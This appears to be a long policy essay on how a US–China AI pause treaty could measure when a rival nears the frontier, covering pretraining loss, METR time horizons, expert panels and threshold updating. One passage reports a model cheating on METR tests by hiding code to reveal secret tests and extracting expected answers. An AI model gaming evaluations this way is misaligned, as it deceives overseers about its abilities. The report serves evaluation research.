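Both developers would have to run their models on the same text. Paloma (Magnusson et al., 2023), an existing benchmark for this, measures loss separately on 546 kinds of English text and code, because a good score on one kind may not carry over to others. For a trigger aimed at China, the test would also need Chinese text, or it might underrate models trained heavily on Chinese.

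The text would have to be new to avoid contamination. Ivanov used only material from after his models' knowledge cutoffs. His losses on web text, code and miscellaneous data agreed closely when compared as groups, but less closely when compared by individual dataset, and the choice of group hardly affected his result. This suggests that negotiators could agree on a broad mixture without arguing over every dataset in it. They would still have to replace the text each round. Under a lag trigger, the leader would then have to keep its old models and run them on each new text, because otherwise nobody could tell when it first reached the rival's present score.

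The parties would also have to agree on how much preceding text a model may read before each prediction, since more context usually makes prediction easier. They would have to test the base model rather than the finished product, because reinforcement learning changes a model's probabilities and therefore its loss. An inspector would need to confirm that the tested model was the one the developer had used to build its best system, not an older or deliberately weakened one.

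Most leading Chinese models have open weights, and when the developer also publishes the base model, anyone can measure its loss without permission. Ivanov did this as an outsider, but had to leave out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it didn't fit on his machine. For these models, loss is about as practical to measure as a benchmark score. Measuring it in bits per byte on a shared text would give a fairly direct comparison, as long as the leader ran its own closed models on the same text.

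Measuring a closed or secret model would require the rival to hand over its base model or let foreign inspectors run it on the rival's own computers. Either could expose its most valuable secret to theft, and the result might halt its own research. The leader would also reveal to the rival exactly how far ahead it was. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed this kind of information, but with numbers that nobody else can reproduce. A rival might agree to the test if both sides took it on the same day and each expected the other to be bound by the result. If it expected the pause to put it at a disadvantage, it could stop publishing base models at little commercial cost, since most customers only want the finished product.

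## The length of tasks an AI can complete as the measure

A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. METR introduced the measure in March 2025 to track AI progress, not to show how close a rival is. For judging a rival, it has two advantages over pretraining loss. Testers run the finished model instead of the base model, and the result is in hours, which a negotiator can understand. *Against the METR graph*, a critique in Transformer, quotes the AI Futures Project calling METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

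### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts with tasks that a computer can score. The set it used in the first half of 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 of them, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

METR then pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as fast as they can. About four people typically try each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). For the 29% of tasks with no valid human times, METR used an expert's estimate instead.

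Next, METR runs the model six times on each task and checks suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, it fits a logistic curve that relates success to the logarithm of task length:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person time t. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so

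50% time horizon = 2^(α/β)

If t is in hours and α and β are both 0.69, the time horizon is two hours. The model should complete 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks, because its odds of success halve each time task length doubles.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the model works alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because many workers could do them in parallel. A treaty would need a similar rule, or the parties could argue about what counts as one task.

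### The trend since 2019

The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), combined two existing collections of tasks with 66 new, shorter ones. It estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the longest time horizon of any model had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

Growth in task length has since sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. After METR added longer tasks in early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* calculated growth of about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown hadn't come by November, when *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) again reported a doubling time of 3.6 months.

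### Testing a 40-hour trigger

A fixed-level trigger could read, "The pause begins thirty days after METR finds that a Chinese developer's best model has a 50% time horizon of at least 40 hours."

In January 2026 that would have looked fairly distant. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls giving only a one-in-five chance that the world's best model would exceed about 40 hours by the end of the year. But METR soon put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours. If that figure doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach 40 hours in August. This fits Faisal's report, based on The Information, that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a work week.

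The leader may have reached this level earlier. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* infers that the model's time horizon probably exceeded 40 hours. Three tasks is a very small sample, but the two dates are about four months apart, as long as the low estimate of the American lead over China.

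If the leader reached 40 hours in August 2026 and Chinese developers are four to eight months behind, they would reach 40 hours between December 2026 and April 2027. By then the leader would be at roughly 85 to 190 hours. Negotiators who had chosen 40 hours as the threshold in January 2026 would have had little more than a year to finish the treaty, and the leader would still have gone well past the threshold before the pause began.

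### Where METR ran out of long tasks

On 8 May 2026 METR added a notice to its results that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks. According to Tokenfeed's *the benchmarks have blinked first*, only five of the 228 tasks were in the longest range. With so few long tasks, the test was close to saturation.

The intervals were already wide before that. METR (2026) warned in January that a time horizon "is not precise" and that readers should take its error bars seriously.

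| Model | METR's estimate | Interval | Doublings in the interval | Months at 3.6 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes | 3.5 | 12.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 3.6 | 13.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 2.7 | 9.7 |

The number of doublings an interval spans is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of its upper end to its lower end. For Mythos Preview, log₂(55/8.5) is about 2.7, and the interval covers almost ten months of progress, longer than the estimated American lead.

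The treaty would therefore have to specify which part of the interval must reach 40 hours. Suppose a Chinese model's interval had the same proportions as Mythos Preview's. The pause would begin at a central estimate of about 75 hours if the lower end had to reach 40 hours, or about 12 hours if only the upper end did.

Some of the error affects every model in the same direction. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis allowing for error in the human times. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would move time horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3, which is more than four months of progress. Counting failed human attempts would raise time horizons by 28 to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

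A gap trigger could use the ratio of the two time horizons, which stays the same if the human times are all too long by the same proportion. The pause might begin when the leader's horizon is no more than twice the rival's, a lag of 3.6 months at the current pace. But this trigger requires a good measurement of the leader, which METR could no longer provide in May. With a fixed-level trigger, testers need enough tasks that take humans around 40 hours and somewhat longer, however far ahead the leader is.

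Using a ratio also assumes that each doubling is about equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve to METR's data and found that this isn't true for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, which are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, each doubling is about equally hard, so the problem matters little for today's best models. Whether this holds at 100 hours will remain unknown until someone builds tasks that long.

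In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The update adds tasks that should take people far longer than the earlier ones. METR evidently still considers time horizons worth publishing for frontier models, but it now supplements them with other kinds of test.

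Timing people on long tasks takes a lot of labor. If four people each attempt a 40-hour task, they need 160 hours in total, so a hundred such tasks would take 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work for one person. The hours needed per task double each time the time horizon doubles. Real projects of that length also tend to depend on colleagues and earlier decisions, so they are harder to turn into self-contained tests.

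### 50% or 80% success

METR publishes time horizons for both 50% and 80% success rates. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests that the 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% horizon. The invented model above has the same ratio, with a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. The 80% horizon must double twice to reach the current 50% horizon, so a rival would meet a 40-hour trigger set at 80% success about seven months later than one set at 50%.

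Whether a 50% or an 80% success rate is the better measure depends on what the parties fear. A hacker who can keep trying needs only one success. A research project in which ten steps must all succeed has an 11% chance if each step succeeds 80% of the time, but only a 0.1% chance if each succeeds 50% of the time.

Repeated attempts help less than one might expect, though. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would help only with the tasks that had mixed results.

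METR rejects a 99% success standard because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. It also says the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. For a trigger, 50% seems better because it starts the pause earlier, and a fixed level usually risks starting it late.

### Tools, spending and cheating

A time horizon measures a model together with its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and lets it work in steps. METR tries out scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks, fixes obvious problems, then runs the full test with a limit on how much text the model may process and checks whether that limit was high enough. This work is called elicitation, and a tester who does it badly or buys too little computing time gets a shorter time horizon from the same model. The parties would have to agree on a budget and on who chooses the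 scaffold, because a rival trying to avoid the pause would prefer a small budget and a poor scaffold.

A model that cheats on the tests can make the result unclear even when its developer cooperates. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR found that the time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such runs. Counting them as failures can make a capable model look weak, while counting them as successes means the score partly reflects skill at breaking the test, which is arguably a dangerous ability itself.

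The full process takes at least one to two weeks, which could fit within a thirty-day clause. METR's coverage is a bigger obstacle. It added Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, but no other Chinese model in the following six months. It warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models. For an open-weight model, it also has to find a provider that runs the model correctly and doesn't keep the private tasks. The parties to a treaty would have to pay METR, or someone else, to test every serious Chinese release.

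### Whether software tasks stand for general ability

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use, partly with weaker data. METR found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. Therefore "a 40-hour time horizon" has no clear meaning unless the treaty names the tasks.

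The choice of tasks can also change which company counts as the leader. In Jaeho Lee's figures, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Fable 5.1 overall but trailed it in software engineering, so a gap trigger based on software tasks would have measured China's distance from Anthropic instead of OpenAI.

Even AI research takes judgement as well as software skill, and a computer can't easily mark work that depends on judgement. METR's November update included some work of this kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed these tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

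The sharpest criticism, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), came a day after the update and compared METR-based estimates with data from work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal time horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or about a year and a half of progress. Naam derived the METR figures from scores on the Epoch index because METR had not measured the models directly, so part of the difference could come from the conversion.

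METR had already conceded much of this point. Its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and it found that models perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test does. Its human completion times also reflect people new to a project. Someone who knows the project might need much less time for a task that takes a new contractor 40 hours, so a model that passed the 40-hour threshold could not necessarily do a week of an experienced employee's work.

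If every model's time horizon is 33 times shorter on real work, the ratio between the leader's and the rival's stays the same, so the shortening matters less for comparing two developers than for choosing a threshold. The ratio would change if the rival had trained mainly on problems that a computer can mark. Reinforcement learning works best on those problems, so such a rival could reach 40 hours on METR's tasks while remaining much further behind in research that takes judgement.

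## Expert judgement as the measure

People can assess research that computers cannot grade. A treaty could therefore let a panel of experts decide whether a rival has reached parity. The panel would weigh benchmark scores, compute estimates and time horizons as evidence.

If a Chinese model matched the leader in mathematics but trailed it in software engineering, a panel worried about automated AI research could give software more weight. The panel could also respond to an ability nobody had thought to test when the parties signed the agreement, such as those Pachocki expects to emerge at lower losses. Existing benchmarks cannot measure or forecast the automation of AI research well enough, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

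Experts can also discount bad evidence for a conclusion and still accept the conclusion on other grounds. In a February risk report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, relying partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey's sample was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A formula with the survey result as an input could not have discounted the survey and used other evidence instead.

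### Designing the panel

Each government will want panel members it trusts. Suppose the United States and China appoint three members each, and those six choose a seventh as chair. If four votes are enough, the chair decides whenever the two sides split. If the rule requires five, the three members from either side can block any finding, so each government has a veto. OpenAI and Microsoft also agreed in 2025 that an expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI.

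The parties must also agree on what the panel may see. Its access could be limited to public releases or extend to staff interviews, training records and unreleased models. For a lag trigger, the panel would at least need to know when each developer first had a model working internally, because the public release may come months later or never.

One question to put to a panel would be "What is the probability that the best model any Chinese developer has today is at least as good at AI research as the best model any American developer had four months ago?" That is better than asking "Is China near the frontier?", because seven members could each understand "near" differently.

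If members answer with probabilities, the treaty needs a rule for combining their answers. Suppose the pause begins at 40%, and the members answer 5, 10, 20, 35, 50, 60 and 70%. The median is 35% and the mean about 36%, so neither starts the pause. If the two members with the highest answers raise them to 100%, the mean rises to about 46% and starts the pause, while the median stays at 35%. The median is therefore safer when members have reasons to exaggerate.

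A deadline has to leave enough time for the assessment without using up the lead. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, nearly two thirds of a four-month lead.

Finally, the parties have to choose what happens if the panel can't decide. If there is no pause by default, a party that wants to continue can withhold evidence. A default pause would let a rival that wants to freeze the leader start one by refusing to cooperate. The parties might instead fall back on a fixed-level trigger based on a public index, which is cruder but doesn't reward either side for stalling.

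### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best recent example of what such a panel might do with a cooperative developer. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not how close one developer is to another.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says METR's study of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the data included scores for unreleased models and the dates when most employees could first use them. METR got more access than it had expected, though Anthropic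 could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The benchmark evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

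| Basis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement of most of the team | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising |
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The interval in the main analysis covers the uncertainty in each model's score, but not the uncertainty from the choice of models or from the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR explained the lower figure of 1.4 by suggesting that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. An unusually slow period before late 2025 could also have made the later pace look faster.

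At 1.1 times its earlier pace, Anthropic would have hardly any acceleration to explain, while at 2.9 times it would make almost three years of earlier progress in one year. METR settled on about 2 times, partly because of evidence other than benchmarks. It also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Tadepalli disputes that share because he counts the growth in research compute as a separate cause.

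Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether a finding depended on them. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the absence of observed bottlenecks among METR's central conclusions. That finding is one of the most alarming, and the redactions make it one of the hardest to verify.

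Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could speed up other developers. McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. A panel that judged parity between countries would include some members appointed by the government whose developers might benefit from the information. Anthropic's reason for secrecy would then be much stronger, and would apply to what the panel could see as well as what it could publish.

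### Embedded evaluators and measures of AI-led research

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that in mid-October it began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. The company says it can't publish everything that bears on safety, so it lets evaluators see the private evidence and report their conclusions. The evaluators should know how tests can go wrong, hold no equity in the company, and not depend on it financially or operationally.

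Complete independence is hard to achieve. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but that companies give it access and free use of their models. One member of the assessment team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. A panel that needs a developer's consent for its next visit has a similar reason to soften its criticism.

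Anthropic wants its evaluators to monitor three measures that it published in September: how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. On the first, it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) explains that an AI that leads makes more consequential decisions, such as the direction of the research, than one that collaborates.

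Deciding whether an AI is leading or collaborating takes judgement. If Claude proposes ten experiments and a researcher approves all of them in a minute, two laboratories could reasonably classify the work differently. Like the share of compute spent on capabilities, a figure based on this classification doesn't measure how good the results are. It would be more useful as a warning that a rival's pace could soon change.

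### Disagreement among insiders

Even people with full access to a laboratory disagree about how fast it is moving. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI below a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, its central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2.

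Anthropic's employees also gave METR different explanations. One said AI made it quick to try ideas that used to take a day or two to implement, and another named hiring as probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The figure is compatible with a much smaller effect on the company as a whole. For example, if AI makes half the work in a project 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times faster.

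A company's public statements can be just as hard to interpret. For example, a laboratory might report that it has found no significant speed-up in its own progress, and a month later one of its executives might say that AI's help in building new models was a major factor in recent gains.

Both accounts could be true. AI might have kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed, or its contribution might have grown during those weeks. "Significant" and "major" are also loose enough to allow almost any combination. But a foreign panel's view of the company would depend heavily on which account it had seen.

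### Judging a rival without its consent

Most of METR's evidence, including internal scores, dates for unreleased models and interviews, would be unavailable for an uncooperative rival. Government testers can run the models that Chinese developers release, but they couldn't test a secret one. CSET found that public information on the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company disclosures. A state project could choose not to publish even those.

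Intelligence agencies might fill some of the gaps, but the American government would be very unlikely to show its sources to members appointed by the Chinese government. Members would therefore vote on different evidence. Those who had seen the secret reports couldn't explain their votes to the others, who would have good reason to suspect that the decision was political.

Members would be under great pressure because a finding of parity could halt training at every leading company on the same day. METR's assessment, published two weeks before Anthropic's record share offering, required no one to stop work. Members who own shares in the leading companies, or hope to work there, could lose money from a pause. Others might want a pause for its own sake and lower their standard of proof to get one.

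### Probabilities, reasons and fixed questions

Numerical probabilities leave less room for evasion, and experts can give them even on questions this uncertain. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) how likely a threefold acceleration would be if tests showed AI systems beating human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. The median answers were 20.5% and 18%, respectively. Both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, an existing benchmark, because many already expected AI to saturate it by 2027. Drafters could use the same method to find out in advance which evidence would change a panel's mind.

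The governments would still have to choose the probability that starts the pause. Let F be the cost of pausing when the rival isn't close, and M the cost of failing to pause when it is. If p is the probability of parity, pausing has the lower expected cost when

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed pause does four times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 20%. The two governments would probably disagree about the relative harms, but they could negotiate a threshold before anyone knew what the panel was likely to conclude. The panel would then estimate only the probability p, and its members would not have to decide whether halting an industry was worthwhile.

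Members could build a track record on questions with clear answers, such as whether a Chinese model will reach a given index score by March. A common scoring method squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. A member who gave 80% to something that happened would score 0.04, and one who gave 50% would score 0.25. But a good record on public releases might not carry over to secret models, since nobody may ever learn whether forecasts about secret models were right.

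Publishing the reasons helps even when much of the evidence is secret. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argued on 6 November that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had read only the redacted version. Anthropic had told investors that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and four days later it disclosed that it had met it. A parity panel could publish each member's probability, any dissent, and a list of the evidence it had to withhold. METR published a similar table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

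Fixing the question in advance stops members from changing the meaning of parity to suit the result they want, but it also limits the panel's freedom to respond to a new kind of ability. The treaty could preserve that freedom by letting the panel report anything alarming at any time and requiring the governments to meet within days of a report. Only the answer to the fixed question could start the pause by itself.

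## Keeping the threshold current as the frontier moves

The frontier will keep moving while governments negotiate and after they sign, whatever measure they choose. Fixed-level, gap and lag triggers go out of date in different ways, and they can give different results for the same models on the same day.

### A worked example

In Epoch AI's index data for December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with 153.99 points. DeepSeek-V3.2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 1 December, scored 144.59, 9.4 points lower.

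The lag depends on when the frontier first passed 144.59. An early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell just short on 9 April 2025, with 144.03. OpenAI's o3 passed it on 16 April, with 146.76. DeepSeek's release came 229 days later, a lag of about seven and a half months.

Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.27, slightly higher than DeepSeek's model. Using Qwen3-Max instead would cut the gap to 8.7 points but leave the lag on 1 December unchanged, because o3 was also the first model to score above 145.27.

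Epoch AI has since re-estimated these scores. In its data of 1 September 2026, Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.06 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 146.47, a gap of only 6.6 points. The lag is still seven and a half months, because o3 is still the first model to score above DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2, 146.5 | 6.6 | 7.5 |
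| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | Kimi K2.6, 151.0 | 10.7 | 5.1 |
| 16 July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | Kimi K3, 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | Kimi K3, 157.3 | 5.2 | 5.9 |

Between December and April, the gap between American and Chinese scores grew by four points, but China's lag shrank by more than two months. American scores had risen faster over the winter than in the previous summer, so each point of the gap represented less time.

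The gap then halved in twelve weeks, mostly because of one release, Moonshot's Kimi K3. Neither side set a record in the next six weeks, but the lag still grew by six weeks because time passed. A trigger set at a five-month lag would have been met on 16 July but no longer met by the middle of August. The treaty would have to specify whether one day below the threshold is enough to trigger a pause.

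The threshold definition would also have to specify which models to compare. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, 17 points above Kimi K3, but Moonshot had released a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October.

### Three ways to count the months

Two models rarely have exactly the same score, so the date on which the leader "first had" the rival's score depends partly on how we define it. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes three options. Counting from the next frontier model above the rival's score underestimates the lag, and counting from the next one below overestimates it. scaling01 prefers the third, which is to fit smooth lines to both sides' scores and compare the lines.

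The choice of how to measure the lag matters most just after the leader has made a big jump. DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.7 when it came out on 20 January 2025. OpenAI's o1 had passed that score 34 days earlier, a lag of 1.1 months. The lag is 4.3 months if measured from the September 2024 release of o1-mini, the next frontier model below R1, and 2.2 months if measured from mid-November, when Epoch's fitted line for the frontier reached R1's score. If the trigger were a lag of under two months, a pause would have started only under the first definition.

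### How each form goes wrong

Suppose negotiators in December 2025 had fixed the threshold at Gemini 3 Pro's level, then the best in the world. In the September data, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max passed that level on 19 May 2026, six months after Gemini 3 Pro came out. Governments would probably still have been negotiating then, and the American frontier was already more than eight points higher.

To avoid this, they could set the threshold far ahead. Epoch finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. If China keeps the same pace and the talks take two years, the threshold has to be at least 28 points above today's best Chinese model, Kimi K3. That puts it at about 185, which is 11 points above Fable 5.2. Nobody knows what a model with that score could do, and therefore whether it would be safe to stop there.

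A gap trigger doesn't go stale in this way, but it doesn't measure danger, because both sides can advance together. From December to September, the best American score rose by 9.4 points and the best Chinese score by 10.9. The Hugging Face attack also happened that summer, and Parrack reports that OpenAI has since warned more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. A trigger set at a gap of three points would never have been met in that period.

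The leader can also set off a gap trigger by slowing down. If American developers had stopped in September and Chinese developers had continued at 14 points a year, the gap would have closed in 4.4 months. Even a six-week delay like Anthropic's would narrow the gap by about 1.6 points. A leader that wanted to avoid a pause would therefore have a reason not to slow down on its own, which is the opposite of what most pause advocates want.

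A leader that wanted a pause could trigger one by withholding its models. Public scores look the same whether a company has stopped its research or only stopped releasing the results. OpenAI cancelled a release in September 2026 over safety concerns, and a cancelled release narrows the public gap even if the company keeps working internally.

### How far behind China is

Published estimates of China's lag run from four to nine months, partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14. Its later comparison found that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and eight points since January 2026. At a rate of 14 points a year, an eight-point gap would take nearly seven months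 to close, not four. Fast American progress just before the comparison could explain the difference, as it does in April's row of the table.

The lag also depends on the skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at hacking, with the closed frontier. If the parties feared cyberattacks most, they might use the 6-7 month lag instead of the four-month average.

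An American government evaluation in May 2026 put Chinese models about eight months behind. A commenter on the forum thread *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* read the result as a sign that DeepSeek tunes its models for public benchmarks. The commenter also offered a less charitable reading, that American models do best on tests only the American government can run, and wouldn't be surprised if a Chinese evaluation reached the opposite conclusion. A forum comment is weak evidence about the evaluation, but Chinese negotiators would surely raise the same objection.

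Other sources describe near parity. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7%, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% in October, the lowest on record. A small percentage gap can still mean a lag of months. In Epoch's September figures, the 5.2-point gap is 3.2% of the leader's score. That percentage means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary, but a government that wanted to claim parity could quote it.

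The lag may now be growing. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the lag could reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect.

### Export controls on computers

The United States has tried before to keep a technical threshold up to date. In the 1990s it required licences to export computers above a set performance level, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). It sorted destinations into tiers and placed China in Tier 3, among the "countries of concern". Presidents changed the threshold periodically as technology advanced, according to Congress's auditing office (GAO, 2006).

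| Change | Announced or agreed | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 3 civilian limit from 7,000 to 12,300 MTOPS | Summer 1999 | August 1999 |
| Tier 3 military limit from 2,000 to 6,500 | Summer 1999 | 23 January 2000 |
| Tier 3 limit to 28,000 | August 2000 | In stages, from October 2000 |
| Level for notifying the government of exports to 85,000 | 19 January 2001 | 20 March 2001 |
| Licensing threshold to 190,000 | 2002 | 2002 |
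| International control level from 28,000 to 190,000 | December 2002 | 10 December 2003 |
| New formula replaces MTOPS | December 2005 | 24 April 2006 |

The 1999 figures come from the Federal Register (1999), the government's official journal. The limit rose 27-fold in about three years, from the old civilian limit to the 2002 threshold.

The president could change the number without a new law, and exporters had reason to welcome every change in the table up to 2003, since each one raised a limit. But other people who had a say delayed the changes. A Commerce Department report, *High Performance Computers* (2002), attributes the delay in the August 2000 changes to a waiting period set by Congress. According to the notice in *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006*, the 2001 change had to wait until 60 days after the president reported it to Congress.

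International agreement took longer. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, revised its list in December 2002. According to *High Performance Computer Update* (2003), the American rule implementing the revision followed a year later. At its recent pace, the AI frontier advances about two index points in 60 days and 14 in a year, nearly three times the gap in September 2026.

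Changing the formula took more work than changing the number. Officials had to set control levels in a new unit, weighted teraflops, and amend the related rules (Federal Register, 2006). The president told Congress that the new formula was more accurate and easier to calculate. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the justification did not fully address the requirements of a 1998 defence law. GAO published it two months after the new rule took effect, so exporters were already using the new threshold.

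Presidents raised the export limit because computers had become faster, which kept ordinary machines below it. But if governments kept raising a pause threshold because AI had become more capable, the rival might never reach it, and the pause would never begin.

### Ways to update a threshold

The simplest remedy is a scheduled review. Under the October 2000 rule, agencies had to re-examine the control levels by December (Federal Register, 2000), and President Clinton reported the next increase to Congress in January. An AI treaty would need reviews at least that often, because Epoch AI finds that GPT-4 led its index for about a year but no later model has led for much more than three months.

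The dates of scheduled reviews are known in advance, so developers can time releases and lobbying around them. If the parties can't agree on a new threshold and the old one stays in force, whoever benefits from it has little reason to compromise. The treaty could instead specify a stricter threshold that applies automatically unless both sides approve a new one.

Automatic indexing avoids the negotiation by raising the threshold according to a formula:

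T(y) = T₀ + r × y

Here T₀ is the threshold at signing, y is the number of years since then, and r is the expected yearly rise. The formula doesn't use the leader's actual score, so the leader slowing down doesn't affect the threshold.

The risk is a bad forecast of r. Non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year. If drafters had started from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 130 in June 2024 and used that rate, the threshold would have been about 133.5 when DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.7 seven months later. The newer rate of 14 points a year has also already produced a forecast that was too low. Epoch's September trend line put the frontier at about 168 in early November 2026, but Fable 5.2 scored six points higher. The November change in method explains little of the difference.

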